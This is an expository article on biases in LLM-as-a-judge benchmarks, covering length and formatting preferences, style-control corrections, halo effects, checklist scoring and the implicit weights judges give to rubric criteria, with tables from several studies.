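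The middle term is the length effect. Its coefficient *φ* corresponds to *β*, although the regression estimates it separately for each model. The term divides the length difference by its standard deviation *s* and applies tanh, which flattens large values. A gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a gap of two counts as 0.96, so an answer that is already long gains little by growing further.

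The correction fits this equation to the recorded verdicts. It then sets the length term to zero, as if both answers had been equally long, and averages the predicted probabilities over the 805 instructions. The result can still be read as an ordinary win rate.

The adjustment raised the ranking's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the improvement narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The adjustment also made the benchmark harder to game. GPT-4 Turbo's score now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed prompts, and the relative spread across prompts fell from about 25% to 10%.

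The correction worked better for some models than for others. Claude 2.1's score varied by 15.2 points between the concise and detailed prompts before the adjustment, and by 12.1 points after it. Win rates alone can't show whether the regression removes too little or Claude 2.1 gives better answers when asked for detail.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A Mistral-based model from Snorkel, whose answers were about 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost its 19-point lead over that GPT-4 version. Proprietary models generally gained, and open models tuned on human preferences generally lost, which Dubois and colleagues think is consistent with open-model developers having exploited the length bias.

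A developer could game this kind of correction by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their losses to their short length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the resulting set scored 3.7% on the uncorrected benchmark and 25.9% with a naive version of the correction. A penalty on large values of *φ* reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected score.

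A more basic objection is that some of what makes answers longer is useful to the reader. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits a win rate into desirability, which covers length-independent qualities such as correctness, and information mass, the amount of information in an answer, which depends on length. Its experiments suggest that longer answers win largely because they contain more information. A regression on length alone doesn't separate useful information from padding, so it discounts both.

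Style control can also work against the rubric. Arena-Hard's rubric includes concision as a criterion, but Yorke notes that, according to the benchmark's documentation, the official configuration includes style control. Style control estimates how length affects the verdicts and removes that effect, including any credit the judge gave for brevity because of the rubric.

### Which way current judges lean

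*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the base answers, which averaged 64 words, then expanded them to an average of 178 words. The expansions were meant to add no new facts. Each judge's score is the share of pairs where it preferred the longer answer minus the share where it preferred the shorter one. Scores run from −1 to +1, and ties count as zero.

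Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, used a different measure on 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's. They calculated the correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's verdict on the pair. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, which would mean that length accounts for at most about a hundredth of one percent of the variation in verdicts.

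| Judge | Preference for longer answers, basic prompt (Soumik) | Same, with rubric and reasoning (Soumik) | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 0.0035 |

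The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Soumik's pairs hold the content roughly constant and vary the length, so they come close to measuring *β* directly. The MT-Bench answers differ in quality as well as length, so the correlation mixes the two effects. In the earlier example, where the longer answer is slightly worse, a judge with a *β* of +0.2 would prefer the longer answer exactly half the time. The correlation would be zero even though the judge favours length.

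That shows how both results could be right, but it doesn't fully explain the second. It would be a strange coincidence if quality offset length almost perfectly for 21 judges with different preferences. Even a judge with no length bias should show some correlation if longer answers in MT-Bench are better or worse on average than shorter ones. Figures this close to zero need checking against the individual verdicts before anyone relies on them. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that the problem is solved, because they used a single rubric and switched off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering.

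Soumik's figures are better evidence about *β*, but they come from a small experiment. Claude's −0.12 is a difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance. In 16 pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original. The judges also date from 2024 and 2025. The data support a clear preference for longer answers in Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no clear preference in GPT-4o and Claude under the basic prompt.

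The change between prompts may matter more for rubric design. In the combined setup, the judge saw each pair in both orders, reasoned step by step, and scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth. Four of the five judges moved towards preferring longer answers, and GPT-4o went from neutral to +0.28. For GPT-4o at least, the reasoning instruction seems to account for most of the shift, although completeness and depth are easier to show in a longer answer and no criterion rewards brevity. Asking GPT-4o to reason without the rubric had already moved it to +0.26.

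In another experiment, reasoning reduced the appeal of longer answers. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, had a model make the worse answer in each pair wordier. A small judge, Qwen3 4B, scored 73.86 out of 100 for robustness to this change without reasoning and 83.48 with it. The results probably differ from Soumik's because one answer in each of these pairs was verifiably better. Reasoning can help a judge find the mistake in a long wrong answer. Soumik's pairs usually contained no mistake, so a judge looking for reasons to prefer one answer may well have settled on the extra detail.

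### Comparing judges with people

A judge that prefers longer answers may only reflect human taste, which most of these benchmarks are meant to predict. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad et al., 2026) tested this by comparing judges and people on the same 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. People chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time, while the twelve judges averaged 64.9%. Ten of the twelve chose it more often than people did.

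The excess grew with the length gap, as the formula predicts. When the two answers differed in length by less than a quarter, judges and people favoured the longer one about equally on overall quality (a difference of −0.2 points). When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose the longer one 9.1 points more often than people did.

The excess also depended on the criterion. It was 6.5 points when judging which answer sounded more natural, and 1.4 points when judging which better completed the request. This suggests that a rubric can change the effect of length without mentioning length, by including a quality that the judge associates with fuller answers.

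Mikhailov and colleagues point out that length and content vary together in their data, so the judges' extra preference might be for something in long answers other than length. Only one person labeled each pair before a review, and tastes vary. In Hindi, where people favored longer answers especially often, the judges chose them slightly less often than people did. Still, this measure is the most useful of the three for a benchmark that aims to predict human preference, because it counts a preference for longer answers as bias only where it exceeds people's own.

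### Which models write long

The effect of rewarding brevity or detail also depends on how much models differ in response length. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* using YapBench, which has 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. Each prompt comes with the shortest answer that is still correct and clear, and the score is the number of extra characters a model writes. For "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" the reference answer is "Jupiter". GPT-3.5 Turbo gave exactly that answer, while DeepSeek V3.2 added a bulleted list of facts and a closing summary.

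The prompts fall into three groups: vague or empty messages, factual questions, and requests for a single line of code. The overall index averages the median excess in each group. These are some of the 76 results:

| Model | Overall index | Vague messages | Facts | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66.3 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
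| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Grok 4 | 126.3 | 129 | 248 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 539.8 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

If these habits carry over to a benchmark's prompts, a rubric that rewards concision should help GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5, and a judge that rewards detail should do the opposite.

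A model's developer is a poor predictor of whether the model would gain. GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7, both from the same company, are near opposite ends of the list, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote almost three times as much excess text as Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models are only slightly wordier on average, with a correlation of 0.21 between release date and index.

Which model gains also depends on the mix of prompts. On factual questions, GPT-5 added 8.5 characters and Grok 4 added 248. On one-line coding requests, GPT-5 added 21 and Grok 4 added 2. A rubric that rewards concise answers would therefore help GPT-5 on factual questions and give Grok 4 a small edge on one-line coding requests.

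These predictions are tentative because YapBench contains no essays, long explanations or hard programming problems, and a model that pads a one-word answer may still be concise on a hard question. YapBench also doesn't check whether answers are correct, on the grounds that nearly any current model can answer its prompts. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and many now have successors. The predictions would be firmer if benchmarks published each model's average answer length next to its score, as AlpacaEval's table did in 2024.

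### When a short answer is better and when it isn't

Brevity is a reasonable thing to ask for, so a judge that prefers short answers is not necessarily biased. If its rubric rewards brevity, it is working properly. For the question about the largest planet, "Jupiter" is better than a longer answer under almost any sensible rubric, because the user doesn't need the extra text.

Suppose a user asks how to undo their last commit in Git, the tool programmers use to save versions of their work. A short answer gives the command `git reset --hard HEAD~1`, which undoes the commit but also discards the changes it contained. A longer answer adds that replacing `--hard` with `--soft` keeps those changes. The extra sentence could keep the user from losing a day's work, so ranking the shorter answer higher would be a mistake.

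A legitimate brevity criterion penalises words the user doesn't need, while a length bias responds to word count regardless of need. *GOPO* (2026), a paper about training language models, comes close to the right wording by having its judge assess whether a response is "appropriately concise or detailed relative to what the question asks for". This is more precise than asking for a concise answer, although the judge still has to work out what the question requires.

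A benchmark can test whether its judge distinguishes filler from needed content by using two sets of answers, one padded with filler and one with needed content removed. In addition to padded pairs, Soumik showed the judges 25 thorough answers, each next to a version cut to about 40% of its length. Under the basic prompt, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose it and also slightly preferred answers without padding.

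A rubric like Arena-Hard's calls for that combination. A score of −0.12 on padded pairs can be called a bias only if the rubric specifies how the judge should treat padding. It is a small bias if the rubric instructs the judge to ignore length, but if the rubric instructs the judge to penalise excess, the same score suggests that the judge isn't following that instruction strongly enough.

### Why checklists favour long answers

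Some benchmarks replace general criteria with a checklist of things a good answer should contain. This makes the judge's task more definite, but simply adding up the points for each item gives long answers an advantage.

Suppose the question is "My laptop won't connect to the hotel Wi-Fi. What should I do?" and the checklist gives an answer one point for each listed suggestion it includes.

| Checklist item | Short answer | Long answer |
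|---|---|---|
| Open a browser to find the hotel's login page | 1 | 1 |
| Turn off any VPN | 1 | 1 |
| Forget the network and rejoin it | 0 | 1 |
| Restart the laptop | 0 | 1 |
| Check the date and time settings | 0 | 1 |
| Ask the front desk | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **2** | **6** |

The short answer names two likely causes in two sentences. The long answer covers every item on the checklist but also recommends reinstalling the operating system, which is bad advice. It still gets full marks because no checklist item penalizes bad advice. Under this scoring rule, adding text can raise the total but never lower it.

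Longer answers score higher on average against a checklist, even when their sentences cover items only by chance. If each sentence has an independent 10% chance of covering any given item, an answer of *n* sentences covers that item with probability 1 − 0.9^*n*. On a six-item list, the average score is 2.5 points for five sentences and 4.8 for fifteen. A judge that marks every item correctly and has no length bias would still rank the wordier model higher.

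The checklist's author can fix this by including items that subtract points. For the Wi-Fi question, the checklist could deduct two points for suggesting an unnecessarily drastic step and one for listing unlikely causes before likely ones. Giving more points for mentioning the login page than for mentioning the front desk would also help, since a short answer usually covers the important items first. A cap on length is cruder, because it would also penalize the extra sentence in the Git answer.

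### Telling the judge how to treat length

The easiest remedy would be to add a sentence to the judge's prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to tell the judge to penalise unnecessary length, or to cut all answers to a fixed length before judging. It presents this advice as standard practice but reports no test of it. Cutting answers is risky, since a complete answer may lose to a worse one just because its ending was removed.

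MT-Bench's pairwise prompt tells the judge to ignore length, and other benchmarks have adopted similar wording. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reprints the RewardBench 2 prompt, which includes "level of detail" among its criteria and then adds "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation". A judge can follow both instructions by crediting relevant detail but not repetition. An experiment could test whether judges do this by adding or removing the sentence about length while keeping the rest of the prompt the same, but none appears to have been published.

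The closest results are indirect. None of the prompting and voting strategies for which Soumik reports results reduced the preference for longer answers in every judge, but these strategies targeted judging errors in general, and none included a plain instruction about length.

Yorke's accuracy-first rubric, which drops the request for concision, barely changed the aggregate score. This is weak evidence that the word "concise" has little effect, because the rubric changed other instructions too. Also, if the two models compared, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, write answers of similar length on those prompts, *ℓ* is close to zero and the score would barely change even if the judge responded strongly to the word.

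A proper test would use three versions of one rubric that differ only in whether they tell the judge to ignore length, tell it to prefer concise answers, or don't mention length. The judge would apply each version to padded pairs (an answer and a padded copy), shortened pairs (a complete answer and a cut copy), and the ordinary answers of a few dozen models, with repeat runs to measure noise. If the instruction to ignore length works, the judge should show almost no preference within padded pairs but still choose complete answers over cut ones. If the instruction to prefer concise answers works, padded answers should lose. If complete answers also lose to their cut copies, the judge is favoring shorter answers even when they are incomplete.

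## What judges reward as clarity and structure

"Clear" and "well structured" are harder to define than length. A clear answer may use short, easy sentences, make an unambiguous claim, put its points in a sensible order, or suit what its reader already knows. Structure may mean that each step of an argument follows from the one before, or that the answer has headings and bullet points.

Suppose a user has $1,000 to spare and asks whether to put it towards a car loan at 7% interest or into a savings account at 4%. One answer is a single paragraph:

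> It's better to put it towards the loan. Over the next year that saves you about $70 in interest, while the savings account would pay $40, so you come out about $30 ahead. The exception is if you have no other money for emergencies, because you can't easily get a loan payment back.

The other answer has three bold headings. "Paying off the loan" has the bullets "You'll owe less" and "You'll pay less interest". "Saving" has the bullets "Your money grows" and "It's there when you need it". The text under "Bottom line" is "Both are smart moves! Choose what fits your goals."

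| What the judge takes the words to mean | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | Bullets | No sentence is longer than six words |
| A claim nobody could mistake | Paragraph | It says where to put the money |
| An argument in order | Paragraph | The sums support the advice, and the exception follows |
| Visible layout | Bullets | The reader can find each option at a glance |

A judge who takes clarity to mean fit to the reader could favor either answer. Someone who finds percentages difficult may take in the bullets more easily, but they still won't know what to do with the $1,000. If the rubric's only criterion is a clear, well-structured answer, the judge has no guidance on which of these readings to use.

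Researchers have the same trouble with such words. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao et al., 2024) reviews about 300 papers on rating generated text and reports that some define the same term in conflicting ways, while others define it so vaguely that a rater can't tell what it covers.

### Full marks for understandability

*HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) scored understandability, which is close to the everyday sense of clarity, separately from other qualities. Four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and a Cohere Command model) answered instructions from seven collections. Four evaluators then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness, with a separate question for each. Two evaluators were groups of paid workers, from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Scale AI.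 The other two were GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which therefore also rated their own answers.

GPT-4 did best overall, with the top score in 10 of the 20 combinations of evaluator and criterion. Claude v1.3 led on understandability and harmlessness, though often by a narrow margin.

The evaluators disagreed most about conciseness and understandability. The two model judges were harsher than the human workers on conciseness and more lenient on understandability, where they usually gave 5 out of 5. Instructions may explain part of the gap, because the workers received guidelines and graded examples that the model judges didn't.

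A criterion can't separate models if nearly all of them get full marks on it. Suppose a judge rates 100 answers from each of two models and gives only 4s and 5s. One model gets ten 4s and averages 4.90, while the other gets six and averages 4.94. The difference comes from four answers, and chance would often produce a gap that size. This is a reason to give little weight to Claude v1.3's narrow lead on understandability.

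A ceiling like this also lowers a judge's correlation with people's scores, because scores that are nearly always 5 hardly vary. The high marks are deserved if all the models write understandable English, but the workers gave lower marks more often, so the judge's leniency is probably part of the explanation.

Newer judges are also poor at telling answers apart on understandability. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) had seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate chat replies on five criteria. They estimated each criterion's reliability, meaning the share of variation in the quality estimates that reflects real differences between replies. Understandability had the lowest reliability for every judge, at 0.34 to 0.53, below the usual minimum of 0.7.

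The judges could mark understandability only as yes or no, which loses detail. Groundedness also had a yes-or-no scale but reached 0.70 to 0.73, so the scale can't be the full explanation. A likely reason for the difference is that nearly every reply was understandable.

For three other criteria, Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one, and reliability rose to between 0.90 and 0.95. Using seven points did not consistently raise it further. They did not test this change on understandability, but benchmark designers could try it there, provided the extra levels describe differences a judge can detect. One level might be for answers that make the reader reread a sentence, and a lower one for answers that make the reader guess a missing step.

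### When a coherence score measures accuracy

A judge that spreads out its scores may still score the wrong quality. Hu and colleagues took 1,000 short texts, such as summaries of conversations, and damaged them in 18 ways. Each kind of damage targeted one quality, and human annotators checked a sample to determine which criteria it should affect. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and damaged texts on 11 criteria.

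In one summary, Josh wants to buy a tablet, Brian tells him that other brands are better than Apple, and Josh plans to call Brian after work "to talk about it". One edit swaps the first and last sentences, so the summary opens with a call about "it" before mentioning a tablet. Another has Brian recommend Apple, which contradicts the conversation. The table gives the average number of points GPT-3.5 took off for four of the edits.

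| Edit | Fluency | Coherence | Simplicity | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Needlessly complex sentences | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| A fact that contradicts the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 |

GPT-3.5's coherence score depended far more on accuracy and spelling than on sentence order. Putting sentences in the wrong order is one of the clearest ways to make a text less coherent, yet it barely lowered the score. A false fact, which leaves the order intact, lowered it by 2.91 points. The simplicity score has the same problem, since contradicting the source lowered it over four times as much as complex sentences did.

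GPT-4 was better at noticing the intended damage but worse at ignoring irrelevant damage, especially bad grammar and contradictions. Telling the judge to rely only on the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. More detailed definitions hardly changed the scores, which is similar to what Murugadoss and colleagues found with GPT-4 Turbo.

Both of these judges are old, but newer ones have related problems. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges mark 977 Portuguese practice essays on five official competencies. The five scores had an average correlation of 0.26 even after adjusting for the quality of the essay and the strictness of the judge. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a general impression influences each mark.

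Six of the cheaper judges then scored each competency in a separate call, and the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments for its main results to avoid halo effects. Separate judgments probably don't eliminate these effects, though, because Hu and colleagues' judges confused criteria even when asked to score only one.

Trained people show halo effects too. Sunkavalli compared LLM judges with two human raters on two sets of English essays, and no judge had a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone rater. The result depends heavily on the method of calculating the effect, and Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved.

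Judges can also miss a change in what an answer claims, which matters if a rubric uses "clear" to mean that an answer commits to something. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on small edits to either the wording or the claim. The researchers set the cutoff for a changed verdict so that judges stayed steady under rewording. At that cutoff, the judges scored 0.945 for stability but only 0.319 for responsiveness to changed claims. They often detected when a claim covered more cases, but mostly missed when it became more definite. To take an invented example, a judge like this might treat "this may fix the fault" and "this fixes the fault" as the same claim.

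### The same answer with and without formatting

Formatting is much easier to test than clarity, because an experimenter can change it without changing the content. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two versions of an answer to each of 50 questions, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists. In spring 2025, five judges compared each pair in both orders. Like Soumik's length scores, the results run from −1 to +1, where +1 means that the judge always chose the formatted version.

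Soumik and a volunteer also compared 30 of the pairs themselves. The last column sets their choices beside those of the judges.

| Evaluator | All topics | Maths | Coding | Creative writing | Chose the formatted version in 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | 0.00 | 83% |
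| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | −0.45 | 53% |
| Two people | – | – | – | – | 57% |

Three of the judges preferred formatting more strongly than any judge preferred length under the same basic prompt. The preference was strongest on technical questions. Some of this preference may be justified, since numbered steps make a calculation easier to check, but 30 pairs are too few to show whether people also prefer formatting more for maths than for stories.

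Two people are too few to establish what readers like, especially when one of them designed the study. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues) also reports that human evaluators and GPT-4 both strongly prefer lists, links, bold text and emojis. Still, the margin of error on Soumik's 57% is about 13 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% is well outside it.

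Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the preference from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude. It also turned Claude's slight preference for shorter answers into a slight preference for longer ones (+0.06), so benchmark designers who use step-by-step reasoning should measure both preferences.

These pairs have identical content, so formatting only had to break a tie, and they don't show how large a mistake a judge will overlook when the formatting is good. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a tougher design, in which a model rewrites a maths solution in the most polished textbook style it can while keeping the same steps and errors. If a judge fails the plain version of a wrong solution but passes the polished one, formatting has outweighed correctness.

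Judges also react to layout that no reader would value. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) added or removed blank lines, inserted extra spaces and indented lines without changing the words. Four judges got their lowest average reliability scores on these tests, lower than when the words changed, on a benchmark of student essays and another of harmful requests, but not on a third about national security. Each test used only about ten samples, so one changed verdict moves a judge's score by about ten points. The results justify testing on a larger scale, but the samples are too small to rank the judges.

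### How style control adjusts a ranking

The maintainers of a live leaderboard don't control how models format their answers, so they have to estimate the effect of formatting from the votes. Chatbot Arena began doing this in August 2024 with style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. Style control extends the Bradley–Terry model with four measured differences between the two answers: length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

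$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\left(\beta_i - \beta_j + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\right)$$

Here *β* is a model's strength, as in the original Bradley–Terry formula. For each feature *f*, the coefficient *γ* measures how much the feature sways voters, and *z* is a normalised version of

$$\frac{\text{feature}_i - \text{feature}_j}{\text{feature}_i + \text{feature}_j}$$

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the lengths makes it proportional. A 20-token gap gives a value of 0.33 before normalising for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens.

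The regression estimates all the strengths and coefficients together, and the leaderboard then ranks models by *β* alone. The adjusted rank therefore estimates where a model would stand if its answers matched its opponents' in length and formatting. AlpacaEval's correction fits a separate length effect for each model, whereas style control assumes a heading helps every model equally.

LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, far above those for lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). When it left length out, the coefficients rose to 0.111 for lists and 0.056 for bold text. Longer answers contain more of both, so much of the apparent preference for formatting was due to length.

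| Model (August 2024) | Unadjusted rank | Length adjusted | Formatting adjusted | Both adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The first three models started with the same rank and ended up to 14 places apart. ChatGPT-4o stayed first under all three adjustments. Adjusting for formatting affected Claude 3 Opus more than adjusting for length, even though length had the larger coefficient across all votes. This could happen if its answers were of ordinary length but had unusually little formatting.

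Arena-Hard applies style control to an LLM judge's verdicts, so its style coefficients reflect the judge's preferences rather than the public's. Using Arena-Hard's full method, including style control, Yorke gave GPT-4.1 mini a score of 48.0%, just below the baseline's 50%. Yorke's unadjusted scores for the same answers were between 52.8 and 54.0. Style control may account for only part of the gap, because the two methods also count strong preferences differently and the scores came from separate runs. Readers still need to know which method produced a given score.

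The list of features has grown since 2024. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and how positive or negative the answer sounds. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. Among the formatting features, bold text had the strongest link with winning. An answer one standard deviation ahead in bold text had 19% better odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to 54%.

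Adjusting for formatting dropped Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 15th, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. The ratings before and after the adjustment still had a correlation of 0.985. Ranks can move this far when ratings barely change because many of the models have similar ratings.

Zilinskas and colleagues then added length and several measures of language to the analysis. The advantage of bold text fell to 11%, and lists no longer had a detectable effect. A more varied vocabulary was associated with 16.8% better odds. Standard readability formulas, which mostly measure word and sentence length, added little. This suggests that French voters respond more to bold text than to easy sentences, although the formulas only crudely measure how easy a text is to follow.

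### Whether formatting is part of quality

Some formatting helps readers. A cook with wet hands can find step four faster in a numbered recipe than in a paragraph. If people vote for an answer because its layout helped them, correcting for layout discards some of what made the answer good. A textbook chapter from Manning on training models with human feedback argues that style is closely tied to information, and that if training makes a model more fun to use, "that is delivered value".

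The regression doesn't resolve this objection because it doesn't separate useful formatting from decoration. LMSYS acknowledges that its length adjustment has the same problem, since a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. Comparisons by Zilinskas and colleagues didn't show that adjusted rankings agree better with outside tests of ability. There is therefore no general reason to consider an adjusted ranking more accurate.

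A ranking adjusted for layout measures something different from the unadjusted one, and is more useful for some users. A developer can usually get more or fewer bullet points by adding a line to the model's instructions, but can't get better reasoning that way. Someone building a voice assistant has no use for bold text. These users want to know how a model compares after adjusting for layout, while someone who reads the answers as they come may prefer the unadjusted ranking. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both together, which also shows readers how much a model's place depends on the adjustment.

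The objection is also weaker when the votes come from an LLM judge. If formatting counts because readers value it, a judge should give it roughly the weight that readers do. Four of Soumik's five judges chose the formatted version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the two people did, and that excess can't be justified by what readers value. Two people are a tiny sample, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but benchmark developers could measure it for their own judge with a few hundred pairs and more readers.

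Soumik recommends either giving all answers the same formatting before judging or telling the judge to ignore formatting. The first option works for ordinary prose, but it would be a mistake to strip formatting from a comparison table or a block of Python, where the layout carries part of the meaning.

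## How judges weigh the criteria they are given

A rubric can give each criterion a stated weight, such as 60% of the total for accuracy. None of the three benchmark rubrics compared earlier does so, so the judge must supply its own weights. A criterion's implicit weight is how much it affects the judge's overall verdicts.

### Working out weights from verdicts

To infer a judge's implicit weights, researchers ask it for a verdict on each criterion as well as an overall one. Many comparisons are uninformative because the same answer wins on every criterion and overall. Comparisons are informative when the criteria favor different answers. If the judge usually prefers the more accurate answer to the better-written one, it gives accuracy more weight.

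A linear regression makes this inference for all the comparisons and criteria at once:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *o* is the overall verdict on comparison *i*, with the five labels converted to numbers from 1 to 5, and *f* is the verdict on criterion *j* for the same comparison. The regression fits the weights *β* so that its predictions are as close as possible to the overall verdicts, and *ε* is the remaining error. If *β* is 0.6 for accuracy and 0.2 for style, one step up in accuracy raises the overall verdict by 0.6 of a step, and one step up in style raises it by 0.2.

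The usual measure of fit is R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

R² compares the squared error that remains when the regression predicts each verdict from the criterion scores with the total squared error from guessing the judge's average verdict every time. An R² of 0.7 means that knowing the criterion scores removes 70% of the total error, leaving 30% as unexplained variance.

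### A near-perfect correlation with style

The best-known evidence on implicit weights comes from judges that are now old. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) rewrote Arena-Hard's judge prompt around five defined criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge gave a verdict on each criterion and then an overall verdict, without being told how to weight them. Four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assessed models, most of them fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B.

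For each judge, Feuer and colleagues correlated the models' overall scores with their scores on each criterion. The average correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. They concluded that judges implicitly favour style and completeness. One fine-tuned 8B model outranked GPT-4, and they attributed this to the 8B model's wordy and blandly polite answers.

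They also altered the answers of the top-scoring model and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Alteration | How the answers changed | Loss of score |
|---|---|---|
| Bland | As few different words as possible | 8% |
| Wrong | One important fact changed | 13% |
| Compressed | Comments, tips and flourishes removed, lists flattened | 63% |
| Sarcastic | A rude, jeering tone throughout | 96% |

A model with a score of 40 would drop to about 35 with the factual errors and to less than 2 with the sarcasm.

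Altering an answer gives better evidence of a criterion's weight than a correlation does, because the experimenter knows what changed. But these alterations differ greatly in size. In a published example, the answer is a long plan for building a chatbot. The "wrong" version reverses one line to recommend formatting data inconsistently, while the sarcastic version is mocking from start to finish. The 13% loss therefore reflects one bad line, and an answer that was wrong throughout might lose far more.

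The compression result is harder to justify, since under the rubric answers should be concise and the judge should not favour longer ones. Some of the loss may still be fair, because the rewriting instructions were to remove helpful tips along with the padding.

### Why a correlation across models isn't a weight

An invented judge that ignores style completely can produce the same near-perfect correlation. It copies each model's correctness score and reports it as the overall score:

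| Model | Correctness | Style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 42 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 79 | 80 |

Style correlates with the overall score at above 0.999, despite having a weight of zero, because the models that are good at one are good at the other. Feuer and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-4 down to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, so large differences in general ability probably inflated most of their correlations.

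A low correlation can mislead too. If the better models write longer answers, the correlation could be near zero even when a judge gives conciseness real weight, because the most concise models would score lower on the other criteria.

General ability doesn't explain why style correlated more closely with the overall score than correctness did. The judges may have used the style mark to record their general impression. Under the rubric, long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries should lower that mark. The top-scoring model's chatbot plan opens with "What a fantastic idea!", consists largely of lists and ends with a summary, so a judge applying the definition should have marked it down for style. One example can't settle the matter, but it suggests that the 0.999 correlation may reflect how the judges interpreted "style" more than how much weight they gave to good prose.

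### Regressing each verdict on its criteria

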